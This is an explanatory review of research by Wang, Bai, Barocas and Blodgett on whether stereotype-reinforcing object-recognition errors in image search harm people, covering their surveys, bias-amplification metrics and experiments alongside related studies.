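# Who is harmed by stereotyping errors in machine learning: the study by Wang, Bai, Barocas and Blodgett

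## The question the paper asks and the distinctions it draws

Machine learning models learn from large collections of examples and pick up whatever associations the examples contain between social groups and other things. Language models have linked women with homemaking and men with programming, and vision models have linked women with shopping and men with driving. These associations produce systematic mistakes, such as labeling a female doctor a nurse and a male nurse a doctor. Researchers in machine learning fairness, the field that studies how these systems treat different social groups, have mostly assumed that such mistakes are harmful and have seldom asked the people who see them.

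In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United States image search results containing errors and measured their reactions, to learn which errors harm whom, and how. Angelina Wang, a computer scientist who works on fairness and algorithmic bias, and the psychologist Xuechunzi Bai were both at Princeton when they wrote the early versions. Their co-authors were Solon Barocas, an information scientist at Cornell and Microsoft Research, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies the social effects of language technology and was then at Microsoft Research.

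The work went through three versions, and its framing changed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) wrote *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors* as a draft for EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms. They criticised fairness metrics that count every error as equally harmful, and attributed this partly to a preference for equality over equity. A metric that requires the same error rate in every group overlooks that the same error may hurt one group more than another. Wang and colleagues posted a rewritten preprint on 6 February 2024 and revised it on 24 May 2025 for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The rewritten paper opens with a broader criticism, that fairness metrics are rarely based on evidence of how people experience errors. Its abstract also reports that the errors barely changed anyone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour,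 a result that the 2023 abstract leaves out.

### Object recognition and the false positive

The errors come from object recognition, the task of identifying the objects in an image. Photo software such as Apple Photos and Google Photos uses it to let people search their pictures. A search for "oven" returns the pictures in which the model has detected one. Sometimes the model detects an oven where there is none, and this false positive puts a wrong photo in the results. If the wrong photos mostly show women, the results as a whole associate women with ovens, whether or not anyone intended it.

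Wang and colleagues do not study false negatives, such as ovens that a model misses. They reason that enough false positives also hide correct results, because when wrongly retrieved photos of women fill a search for "oven", they push out photos of men who really are standing next to one. This reasoning is fair for a results page with limited room, but less so for someone looking for one particular picture that the search never returns. They also set aside why a model makes a mistake and what users think the reason is. They exclude correct labels too, even when a model found a real oven only because a woman was in the photo.

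### Stereotypes and representational harm

Social psychologists define a stereotype as a belief, usually an overgeneralised one, that links a social group to certain traits or behaviour. They distinguish it from prejudice, which is an attitude towards the group, and discrimination, which is behaviour towards it. The three often occur together. Someone who believes that women are warm but not very competent may feel protective towards them and then pass them over for a leadership post. Stereotypes can also affect the people they target. Women, for example, do worse on a maths exam when an examiner tells them it will reveal their intellectual ability.

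People pick up stereotypes from family, friends, news and mass media. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues proposed that machine learning errors are another source. That proposal is the main reason to expect a page of oven errors to change what a viewer thinks of women.

Fairness researchers distinguish allocative harms from representational harms. An allocative harm deprives people of a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. A representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from Blodgett. If a system wrongly detects an oven in a woman's photo, she loses no money or job, so any harm is representational.

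### What earlier research got wrong

Wang and colleagues first object that machine learning researchers have often relied on their own intuition to decide which associations are stereotypes. In 2017, for example, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues raised concerns about a model that put too many knives, forks and spoons in photos of women and too many keyboards and computer mice in photos of men. The people whom Wang and colleagues surveyed did not, on the whole, see any of these associations as stereotypes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier teams instead asked crowd workers or borrowed inventories from psychology.

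Researchers have also tended to treat errors that fit a stereotype and errors that break it as equally bad, and some have counted any correlation between a group and an object as harmful. Bias amplification, a measure of how far a model's predictions exaggerate a link in its training data, has this weakness because it counts every exaggeration, whatever the object. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues looked at eight methods for removing gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. As far as they could tell, all eight would treat "table" and "apple" the same as "homemaker" and "doll".

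A repair may reduce a model's total errors but increase the harm they do. Suppose a model wrongly finds ten ovens and thirty bowls in photos of women. Engineers adjust it, and it now wrongly finds twenty ovens and ten bowls. Total errors have fallen from forty to thirty, but the oven errors, which might insult somebody, have doubled.

Researchers who study biased models often cite stereotypes to explain why an error matters, but few check whether the error affected anyone. There were exceptions before 2024, including experiments in which skewed image results shifted people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Still, Wang and colleagues are right that the field had many measures of bias and very little evidence about its effects.

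Blodgett had argued part of this case before. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, or standard sets of test items, that researchers use to check language systems for stereotypes. The title comes from an item that begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and offers two continuations. In one, an exchange student stars in art shows and drama performances, and in the other, the student stars on the football team. A model that prefers the art shows scores as more stereotyped, and the benchmark classifies the item under race. But Norwegian is a nationality, the opening sentence is about a fish, and neither continuation is related to that sentence, so nobody could say which one a fair model should prefer.

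The salmon item was extreme, but flaws were common in the benchmarks. Blodgett and colleagues labelled samples from each benchmark and found that the share of items without such flaws ranged from 0% in one part of StereoSet, the source of the salmon item, to 58% in Winogender, a small set of sentences about occupations and pronouns. They also objected that the scoring gave every item equal weight, however harmful its content. The 2021 paper still depended on expert judgement, because four of the researchers decided which items were flawed. For the later paper, Wang and colleagues also asked ordinary people what they regard as a stereotype and then observed how errors affected them.

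### Three kinds of error, two kinds of harm

Wang and colleagues replace the single category of "biased error" with three, sorting false positives by their relation to a stereotype. Wrongly detecting an oven in a photo of a woman is a stereotype-reinforcing error, while wrongly detecting one in a photo of a man is a stereotype-violating error. Wrongly detecting a bowl in a photo of a woman is stereotype-neutral, since people do not associate bowls with either gender. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues concede that the scheme is a simplification and that an error on a stereotyped object might neither reinforce nor violate a stereotype.

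Stereotype-violating errors, such as reporting an oven that isn't there in a photo of a man, had received little attention, and there are two reasons to care about them. First, if engineers make a model less likely to report ovens, they change its errors on photos of men as well as women. To change only the errors on photos of women, they may need data on the gender of the people pictured. Second, falsely reporting ovens in a few photos of men might do some good by weakening the association between women and ovens.

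Wang, Bai, Barocas and Blodgett distinguish pragmatic harms from experiential harms. A pragmatic harm is a measurable change for the worse in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. An experiential harm is a negative feeling that a person reports when they encounter the error. Either can occur without the other. For example, a man might scroll through the oven results and become slightly more convinced that women belong in kitchens, which harms women who never saw the page. Or a woman might find the page insulting even if it changes nobody's opinion of women.

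A stereotype can exist without causing either harm. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues give the example of the widespread belief that children are bad drivers, a stereotype that need not hurt children. The example is a slightly easy one, because the belief is also true and keeps children alive, whereas a model that reports a nonexistent oven is wrong by definition. Still, an error need not cause harm, and the example is enough to show that harm needs separate evidence.

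The decision to count feelings came from a comparison with microaggressions. The 2023 draft uses the philosopher Regina Rini's definition of a microaggression as a small insult or indignity, tied to a person's membership of an oppressed group, that looks minor alone but contributes to a larger, systemic harm. The perpetrator's motive does not matter, and onlookers can easily take the act for an innocent mistake. A recognition error fits this description fairly well. Wrongly detecting an oven in one image is trivial, but the next search may turn up another such error. Since a model has no motive to examine, that leaves the experience of the person on the receiving end.

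Wang and colleagues support this with standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position may know things about it that outsiders miss. They add that listeners have long discounted emotion as a source of knowledge, especially when women express it. They admit that they did the same at first, when they considered only pragmatic harms because they wanted an "objective" measure, and neglected to ask people how they felt.

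Rini's definition covers members of oppressed groups, but the measure this argument led to is a scale from 0 to 9 on which anyone can report a bad feeling. The reactions of some men to some stereotype-violating errors later made this mismatch hard to ignore.

### Two other accounts of harm

Chien and Danks (2024) reached a similar criticism by reviewing existing definitions in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, which the FAccT text cites. They found that nearly all the definitions refer to outward behaviour, such as demeaning language or violence. They argue that the harm lies in what happens to a person's thoughts and feelings, and that behaviour is only a symptom. They list psychological questionnaires that could detect this harm, such as ones for social anxiety or regret over decisions. In their example, ChatGPT names only men when asked for famous soccer stars. Nobody loses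 a job or a loan, but a girl who plays soccer may come to think a career in it less likely.

Chien and Danks also hold that an association between a group and something negative is not always a moral problem, which is close to the point about children and driving. But their main distinction is between mental effects, which include both changed beliefs and hurt feelings, and behaviour, which is the outward sign of those effects. Wang and colleagues group beliefs with behaviour, because both concern how people regard and treat the stereotyped group, and keep the viewer's own distress separate. Their grouping suits an experiment better, since it allows one kind of harm to appear without the other. Chien and Danks propose a plan for measurement but did not run a study of this kind.

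Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system does from the effects of its output. They borrow the distinction from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the salt's arrival is an effect of the request. They treat stereotyping as something a system does, and changed beliefs and the feeling of being harmed as effects. They class the harms in Chien and Danks as effects only. The distinctions in the image search study fit this scheme because its three kinds of error describe outputs and its two kinds of harm describe effects.

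But Corvi and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues, who treat what happens to viewers as the evidence of harm. Corvi and colleagues define representational harm as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which they hold happens when a system produces the output. If they are right, a false oven could do representational harm even if no viewer changed their mind or felt anything, and no experiment on viewers could show otherwise. Their analysis does not fully apply to the oven, though, because it covers single utterances, and the stereotype in a search page lies in a pattern across several photos. They say their framework would need some adaptation to cover patterns.

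### Hypotheses and numbers

Wang and colleagues expected that people would judge reinforcing errors more harmful than other errors, that only reinforcing errors would cause pragmatic harm, and that the stereotyped group would report more experiential harm from reinforcing errors.

Most of the results are coefficients, written b, which give the estimated difference between two conditions in points on the scale used. On the harm scale, which runs from 0 to 9, b = 0.5 means that people rated one kind of error half a point more harmful, on average, than the other. The 95% confidence interval beside each coefficient gives the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, the study has not established that the two conditions differ.

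## Surveys of which objects people see as stereotyped

Researchers need to know which objects people associate with women or men before they can sort errors into those that reinforce a stereotype, violate one or have nothing to do with one. For Study 1, Wang and colleagues recruited 40 women and 40 men in the United States online and asked them whether they associated objects with men, women, both or neither. The objects came from the 80 labels in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photos that researchers use to train and test object recognition. The labels include "oven", "handbag" and "zebra". Each participant judged 20 objects, which gave about 20 judgements per object.

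The researchers asked participants how American society views men and women, and told them to set aside their personal beliefs. That was sensible, because people can report stereotypes they don't hold, such as the idea that women belong in the kitchen.

### Thirteen objects out of eighty

For 13 of the 80 objects, more than half of the participants who judged the label marked it as stereotyped. The objects most often linked to women were handbag (21 of 23 people) and hair dryer (17 of 20), and those most often linked to men were tie (11 of 14) and truck (14 of 18). Oven, the paper's main example, had 12 of 23, so it would have fallen below half if one of those 12 people had answered differently. With so few judgements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%.

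Wang and colleagues report that nobody marked 18 of the objects, among them keyboard, carrot and traffic light, although their object-by-object counts show 16.

These counts weaken the concern about kitchen and computer items that Zhao and colleagues (2017) raised in *Men Also Like Shopping* after training a model on COCO. Of the 22 people who judged "knife", one linked it with women and two linked it with men. One of 26 people linked forks with women, and none of 17 linked spoons with women. None of the 15 people who judged "keyboard" or the 22 who judged "mouse" linked the item with men, though one linked "mouse" with women. Fifteen people is a small sample, but if half of Americans saw keyboards as male, a count of zero would be extremely unlikely.

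Still, participants judged one label at a time, and a fork on its own suggests eating more than cooking. A page of images of women wrongly tagged with knives, forks and spoons might suggest a kitchen, which participants mentioned when they explained why ovens are stereotyped.

### Why people see a stereotype, and why they object to it

Participants who marked an object also wrote a sentence or two on why it was a stereotype and why they did or didn't find it harmful. Wang and colleagues analysed these answers as Study 2.

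Descriptive explanations, which state what a group is like or does, were the most common, at 45%. One participant wrote that "women are often seen wearing handbags and buying them". Another 22% concerned an occupation or role, such as women cooking while men go out to work, and 11% concerned a trait, such as men lazing in their chairs. Only 3% were prescriptive, stating what a group should do. Many objects were stereotyped through their association with something else, such as the oven with the role of cook and the vase with the flowers people put in it.

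People sometimes agreed on a stereotype for different reasons. To explain the stereotype linking cats with women, some mentioned the "cat lady", while others said that women prefer cats to dogs, that cats are feminine animals, or that people call women kittens and cougars.

Participants mostly recognised stereotypes as descriptions of people, but their reasons for finding them harmful were mostly about rules for how people should behave. Wang and colleagues dropped the many answers that merely repeated that the object was a stereotype. Of the remaining reasons, 40% were proscriptive, meaning that they concerned what people must not do. One participant wrote of dining tables and women that "it makes it looked down upon if a man cooks dinner", so a stereotype about women can also restrict men. Another 26% were prescriptive, such as the complaint that women must prepare dinner, and 13% concerned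 a bad trait that the stereotype implied, such as caring too much about looks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the remedy for a stereotype should depend on the reason behind it. If the stereotype describes how women and men currently live, policymakers may need to change society as well as the model. If it is about what women or men should not do, a system could show them doing it. That is reasonable, but an engineer trying to remedy the stereotype about cats would have to choose among several explanations for it.

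When respondents said which gender a stereotype harmed, women named women 79% of the time and men did so 67% of the time. The 95% intervals, 67% to 88% for women and 51% to 80% for men, overlap heavily, so the gap may be due to chance.

All the percentages for reasons are rough because one author sorted the answers and no second coder checked them. The answers also cover objects that hardly anyone marked as stereotyped. One participant, who seems to have misunderstood the task, objected that linking cups with women compares a woman to an object.

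### A second survey and the 50% cut-off

Wang and colleagues repeated the labelling with 120 new participants on OpenImages, a larger photo collection with 600 object labels. More than half of the raters marked each of 249 objects as stereotyped. That is 42% of the objects, compared with 16% in the first survey.

In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues attributed the rise to a change in the survey. In the first survey, marking an object led to follow-up questions, including requests for written explanations, while choosing "neither" did not. The second survey dropped the follow-ups, so marking an object required no extra work. OpenImages also contains more obviously gendered objects, such as lipstick, brassieres and rifles, which could account for part of the rise. But that can't explain why doughnuts counted as stereotyped with men in the OpenImages survey, when only 3 of 19 people had linked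 them with men in the COCO survey.

If the number of stereotypes can more than double partly because a survey is less tedious, crossing 50% doesn't mean much by itself. The second survey was also noisier, with only about ten raters per object. An object that 40% of Americans would link with women would have about a one in six chance of getting at least six votes out of ten and counting as stereotyped. The results are more reliable for objects at the extremes than for the oven, which was at 52% on COCO. For the later ratings of harm, Wang and colleagues used the OpenImages objects with the most agreement.

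### How bias amplification is calculated

Researchers who don't want to run a survey can try to find stereotypes in the data. Bias amplification is the best-known way to do this, and its original version starts with a count. Zhao and colleagues take the training photos that show an object with a man or a woman and work out men's share:

men's share for ovens = photos of men with ovens ÷ (photos of men with ovens + photos of women with ovens)

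They class an object as biased towards men if the share is above one half and towards women if it is below. They then calculate the same share from the model's predictions on new photos, subtract the original share, and average the differences across objects to get an overall score. In a separate collection of activity photos, women were 67% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 17 percentage points.

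The comparison with one half is misleading in COCO, which has about 2.5 times as many men as women. An object with no link to either gender would appear with a man about 71% of the time. The 2017 metric classes ovens as male because men appear in 56% of the photos with ovens. But 56% is well below 71%, so ovens appear with women more often than chance would predict. The participants in Study 1 also linked ovens with women.

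The trained model then reduced men's share to 46%. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the metric showed a change of −0.10, which would mean bias had fallen.

Angelina Wang had identified this flaw before the surveys. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) replaced the threshold of one half with one based on chance. They class an object as male only if the proportion of photos that show both a man and the object exceeds P(man) × P(object), the proportion expected if the two were unrelated. For ovens, the actual proportion is 0.0103 and the expected proportion is 0.0129, so ovens are no longer classed as male.

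They also separate two kinds of mistake. A model may predict keyboards too often in photos of men, or men too often in photos of keyboards. For each kind, they subtract the true rate from the predicted rate, then average over all pairs. Before averaging, they reverse the sign for pairs that occur together less often than chance, so that a positive score always means a stronger link.

The separation shows that the 2017 model's error with keyboards was to predict men too often. Men's share for keyboards had risen from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's predictions. The model reported a man in 78% of photos with a keyboard, when the true figure was 70%, but it reported keyboards in only 0.20% of photos of men, when the true figure was 0.32%. On these figures, Wang and colleagues are mistaken in describing the model as wrongly adding keyboards to photos of men. Much of the measured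 bias came from the model guessing "man" too readily. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted it to predict men as often as they appeared, the 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

### Whether the metrics find the same stereotypes as people

Wang and Russakovsky wrote in 2021 that patterns in the training data can often show which errors are more harmful. Wang and colleagues used the surveys to test part of that idea. For each metric, they compared the survey's list of stereotyped objects with an equally long list of the metric's most biased objects, and counted how many objects appeared on both. They also checked whether the metric assigned each stereotyped object to the same gender as participants did.

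| Dataset | Metric | Stereotyped objects identified | Gender matches participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Zhao and colleagues | 7 of 13 (54%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| COCO | Wang and Russakovsky | 6 of 13 (46%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| OpenImages | Zhao and colleagues | 124 of 249 (50%) | 141 of 249 (57%) |
| OpenImages | Wang and Russakovsky | 120 of 249 (48%) | 153 of 249 (61%) |

On COCO, both metrics do much better than chance, since 13 objects picked at random from the 80 would include about two of the stereotyped ones. On OpenImages, 249 objects picked at random would include about 103 of the 249 stereotyped ones, so finding 120 or 124 is a poor result. For gender, random guessing would be right about half the time.

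Wang and colleagues conclude that engineers who reduce either metric would probably add stereotypical errors. With the 2017 metric, for example, a model could improve its score by predicting more false ovens in photos of women, which lowers men's share of ovens. The repair that Zhao and colleagues proposed would avoid this particular problem because it aims to keep men's predicted share of each object within five percentage points of their share in the training data, so it would raise their share of ovens from 46%. The 2021 metric also avoids the problem because it assigns ovens to women in COCO.

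A simpler and more convincing reason for the conclusion is that both metrics average over every object, so a score, like an error total, can improve while the model wrongly detects more ovens in photos of women. Wang and colleagues inferred this risk from the mismatch with people's judgements, rather than by repairing a model and counting its errors.

Later researchers have kept refining the statistics. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends the directional approach to image captions. *DPA* (2024) addresses balanced datasets, where each object appears equally often with women and men. The older metrics work poorly on these datasets. Balancing the photos would still not remove the stereotype about ovens, because people already hold it.

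### Predicting stereotypes with a language model

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the survey results from the word embeddings of BERT, a language model released in 2018. They trained several standard classifiers to pick out the stereotyped objects in OpenImages. The best reached an AUC of 74%, meaning that it would rank a random stereotyped object above a random unstereotyped one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For predicting which gender a stereotyped object was associated with, the best AUC was 85%. The classifier's mistakes included handbag, the clearest case in the COCO survey.

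BERT is far weaker than current models, so the 74% result doesn't show how well a current model would do. The labels were also noisy, which would limit any classifier. Wang and colleagues would still ask people even if a model could predict their answers, because people can explain and reflect on their judgements, and they judge from their own social position.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence for that view. The researchers had 23 language models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion, and the researchers recorded which other characteristics the models added. They found 1,580 associations that occurred at least twice as often as expected, such as between women and administrative jobs. People and the models then rated how harmful the associations were.

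The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Compared with people, the models on average underrated the harm of associations involving education, income, religion and age, and slightly overrated it for gender. A developer who replaced the human raters with models would therefore neglect some groups more than others.

### Whether a majority should decide

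One objection to the surveys is that a majority of crowd workers shouldn't decide what counts as harmful. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold favours majority opinion, and that stereotypes about "men" often describe straight white men in particular. In Study 1, 55 of the 80 participants were white, and the recruitment platform offered only "male" and "female" as genders.

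The objection is weaker against labelling stereotypes than against judging harm. A stereotype is a widely shared belief, so counting how many people recognise it is a reasonable way to find one. Wang and colleagues applied the cut-off only to whether an object was stereotyped, and asked about harm separately. But a majority can miss an association that hurts people. Three of 15 participants linked cows with women, and one explained that "stupid cow" is a typical insult. The cut-off excludes cows, yet labelling a woman a cow in a photo app would plainly insult her.

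Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters directly about harm. They recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, balanced by gender, and about eight of them rated each association. Raters said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and it counted as harmful if the median was at least 4 ("agree"). The researchers told raters to give their personal views rather than society's, the opposite of the instructions in Study 1. They also asked separately whether the pattern was common in real life, so a rater could call an association both accurate and harmful. One appendix instead describes a scale of acceptability, on which a high score would have the opposite meaning, but the instructions participants saw match the main text.

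Asking for personal views suits a question about harm, but it makes the choice of raters matter more. About 90% of the panel was white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because they expected raters with opposing cultural views to make the results less clear, and they accept that British raters may miss stereotypes that matter elsewhere. Small panels also produce odd results, such as the fifth-highest average harm rating going to the link between living in a city and having no children.

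Researchers can also choose raters who know the culture. For *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of bias in question answering, Bangladeshi students judged whether people in Bangladesh would recognise each stereotype and which group it targeted. The students agreed well with one another, and better in Bangla than in English. University students don't represent the whole population of Bangladesh, but they are better placed than an American or British panel to recognise its stereotypes.

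Developers face the same problem when they use such measurements. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems. Several said they needed to know who might be harmed in a particular setting and how, which they often couldn't learn from general-purpose tests. One asked of a bias score, "when will this number become problematic?" For stereotypes, a developer could avoid a single cut-off by giving more weight to errors on objects that more people recognise as stereotyped. Errors on handbags (91%) would then count for more than errors on ovens (52%), and errors on cows would still have some weight.

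## Experiments on whether errors change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour

After finding out which objects people link with women, Wang and colleagues tested whether errors on those objects change how people regard women. For Study 3a they recruited 600 people in the United States, half of them women, and randomly assigned each person to see one of three kinds of search page. They expected only the page that reinforced a stereotype to cause pragmatic harm, which is a change for the worse in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

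### The three search pages

Participants imagined that the page came from their own phone and that they were looking for a photo they had taken of someone with an object, such as an oven. The page showed eight photos, five with an oven and three without, each labelled "In image" or "Not in image". The three without an oven were real false positives from a vision model trained on COCO. The researchers left out absurd errors, such as an oven reported on a sports field.

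On the reinforcing page, the search word was "oven" and the three wrong photos all showed women. The neutral page had the same eight photos, but the search word was "bowl". All five correct photos contained both an oven and a bowl, and the three wrong ones contained neither, so the same photos were correct or wrong for both words. Because the photos were the same, the women's looks, clothes and the rooms they stood in couldn't explain any difference between the people who saw these two pages. On the violating page, the search word was "oven" again, but the three wrong photos showed men. This page controlled for the possibility that the word "oven" makes people think of housework whoever is in the photos.

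Half the participants saw pages about hair dryers instead, with toothbrushes as the neutral object. Each combination of page and object therefore had 100 people.

Because of this tight control, the pages were nearly identical. People who searched for "bowl" also saw five ovens and the same three women, so their page differed from the reinforcing one by only one word.

### Eleven measures and no clear difference

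Participants described the page in a few sentences, did two labelling tasks, looked at the page again and then answered questions. To measure beliefs, the researchers asked whether women or men use ovens and bowls more, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and how competent women are. To measure attitudes, they asked how much respect, pity, disgust and envy participants felt towards women, and used a short scale of benevolent sexism, the kindly but patronising view of women as people who need men's protection. They did not ask about hostile sexism because people tend to hide it.

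The labelling tasks measured behaviour. In one, participants chose three tags for a picture of a person with an oven and a bowl, and "oven" scored higher the earlier they listed it. In the other, they captioned a picture of a man and a woman with one of the objects, and the caption could reveal which person they imagined using it. Online workers often produce labels like these for training data, so if errors change how people label images, the stereotype could pass to the next model.

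With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" difference about 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported as significant. After this correction, the reinforcing page did not differ significantly from either of the other pages on any of ten measures.

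The researchers treated the eleventh measure, the captions, as exploratory. The instructions in the oven version confused people so much that only the hair dryer captions were usable, and the researchers report no significant differences there either. Their table gives captions of women an average warmth score of 6.75 after the reinforcing page, against 1.18 and 1.30 after the others, with margins of about 0.4. Such a large difference doesn't fit the report of no significant differences, so 6.75 is probably a misprint.

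Wang and colleagues write that beliefs, attitudes and behaviour stayed "stable before and after" the exposure. But participants answered only afterwards, so the study compares groups and cannot show whether any one person changed.

The questions could detect some differences. In the 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues report that women linked homemaking with women more strongly than men did, by 1.98 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Women also scored lower on benevolent sexism. But a gap between women and men is much easier to detect than the effect of three photos.

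### How small an effect the study could have missed

A result of "no significant difference" is only as informative as the sample is large. Wang and colleagues aimed for 50 women and 50 men per page and object, without calculating what effect that number could detect. The standard formula for comparing two groups gives an estimate:

smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ people per group)

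The factor of 2.8 combines the 5% threshold with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 200 people per page, combining ovens and hair dryers, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and it rises to about 0.40 with 100 people per page, for ovens alone.

Those figures ignore the correction for multiple comparisons. With it, they would rise to about 0.36 and 0.52 if the page had really changed only one of the ten measures. Even without the correction, a true effect of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, would have shown up only about half the time with 200 people per page and less than a third of the time with 100.

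The study therefore gives fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it does little to rule out a small one. A small effect could still matter because millions of people search their photos.

The exposure was also brief, with the stereotype appearing in three photos during a survey of about ten minutes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures were explicit, so participants reported their own views and could make themselves look better. They also note that their slider was coarser than the exact percentages earlier researchers had requested.

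The labels may matter more than any of this. "Not in image" showed participants that the machine was wrong, so they saw three women without ovens. A real photo app wouldn't print the label, but anyone looking for an oven would notice it was missing. The labels are therefore less artificial than they seem, and false positives may be a weak way to teach people a stereotype.

Wang and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the errors cause "experiential, but not pragmatic, harm". This is too strong, because the study could have missed small effects. Elsewhere they warn readers not to take the result as evidence that such errors are harmless, because harm may build up over years. That warning is sound, but they also say the study found nothing "likely because" the effects are too diffuse and long-term to measure this way. The data are equally consistent with there being no effect.

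### Experiments in which images did change beliefs

Earlier researchers had found small effects in studies of occupations. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Matthew Kay and colleagues (2015) found that skewed search results accounted for about 7% of a person's opinion of how many women work in an occupation. Danaë Metaxa and colleagues (2021) found rises of roughly 5% in such estimates, with wide variation, as women's share of the images went from 10% to 50% to 90%. They also estimated that people found an occupation 0.146 points more inclusive on a seven-point scale, but the interval ran from −0.16 to 0.45, so there may have been no change.

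In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) got much larger effects by choosing jobs that few Americans know. They showed 130 people image results for chandlers, drapers, perukers (wig makers) and lapidaries (gem cutters) that were either 90% men or half men and half women. Beforehand, participants mostly guessed that a member of each profession would be a man. After the balanced results, 58% of answers named a woman, compared with 31% after the male-heavy ones. Participants were also more likely to choose a female job candidate over a male one after seeing the balanced results.

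The balanced results, which contradicted the original guess, caused nearly all the change. The male-heavy results did not make the guess significantly more male. In a second experiment with 137 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio found that answers did move in both directions, but results that were 70% women moved them about three times as far as results that were 90% men.

Images can also strengthen beliefs about familiar jobs. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group looked up 22 occupations on Google and uploaded an image of each, a second group uploaded a written description of each instead, and a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from −1 (women) to 1 (men). The image group's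 ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. For "model", the average rating was −0.62 after images and −0.32 after text.

A shift of 0.06 on that scale corresponds to 0.6 points on the scale from −10 to 10 in Study 3a. Judging by how widely answers to the homemaker question varied, Study 3a could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. It would probably have missed an effect this small, so the two results don't contradict each other.

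Guilbeault and colleagues also used an implicit association test, in which researchers infer an association from how quickly people sort words under different pairings. Here the pairings were men with science and women with liberal arts. People who had searched for images showed more bias than the control group, both immediately and three days later, but not significantly more than people who had searched for text. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive, partly because scores on this test varied between their studies. The three-day result is therefore weak evidence that one session of searching has lasting effects.

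### Learning from a biased machine over time

Repeated exposure may matter more than any single page. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants saw a set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first participants answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

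New participants then made 300 such judgements, seeing the network's answer after each of their own. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before this, 50.7% in the first block with the network and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

Glickman and Sharot found almost no effect after the first block, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single search page. The effect was also smaller when they told participants that the network was another person. They suggest that people learn a machine's bias because they assume the machine judges better than they do. A "Not in image" label would undermine that assumption. They also report that, in another experiment, images of financial managers from a popular AI image generator made people's judgements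 more biased.

Judging sad faces is very different from holding sexist beliefs, however. People have little reason to defend an opinion about a crowd they saw for half a second, but they have often held their beliefs about women for decades.

### Whether contradicting a stereotype weakens it

Study 3a offers little evidence on whether falsely detecting an oven in a photo of a man weakens the stereotype, because Wang and colleagues compared the stereotype-violating page with the stereotype-reinforcing page but did not report a comparison with the neutral page.

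Sim, Brigham and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (2025), which reports three studies with a total of 1,881 people. Participants used what they believed was a new image generator and saw four pictures for each of twelve occupations, such as physicist and nurse. The researchers controlled how many pictures showed women. They used an implicit association test to measure how much more strongly people linked brilliance with men than with women. Higher scores in the table mean a stronger link with men.

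| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| All fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Half women, half men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not raise implicit bias. Sim and colleagues suggest that people already held the association so strongly that a few more examples made no difference. In Study 1, pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered bias by 0.29 standard deviations. In Study 2, people who saw these pictures had significantly lower bias scores than people who saw no pictures (p = 0.049), but not significantly lower scores than people who saw neutral objects. The effect disappeared in Study 3. Sim and colleagues speculate that political news in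 February 2025 may have worn participants out, but they have no evidence for this.

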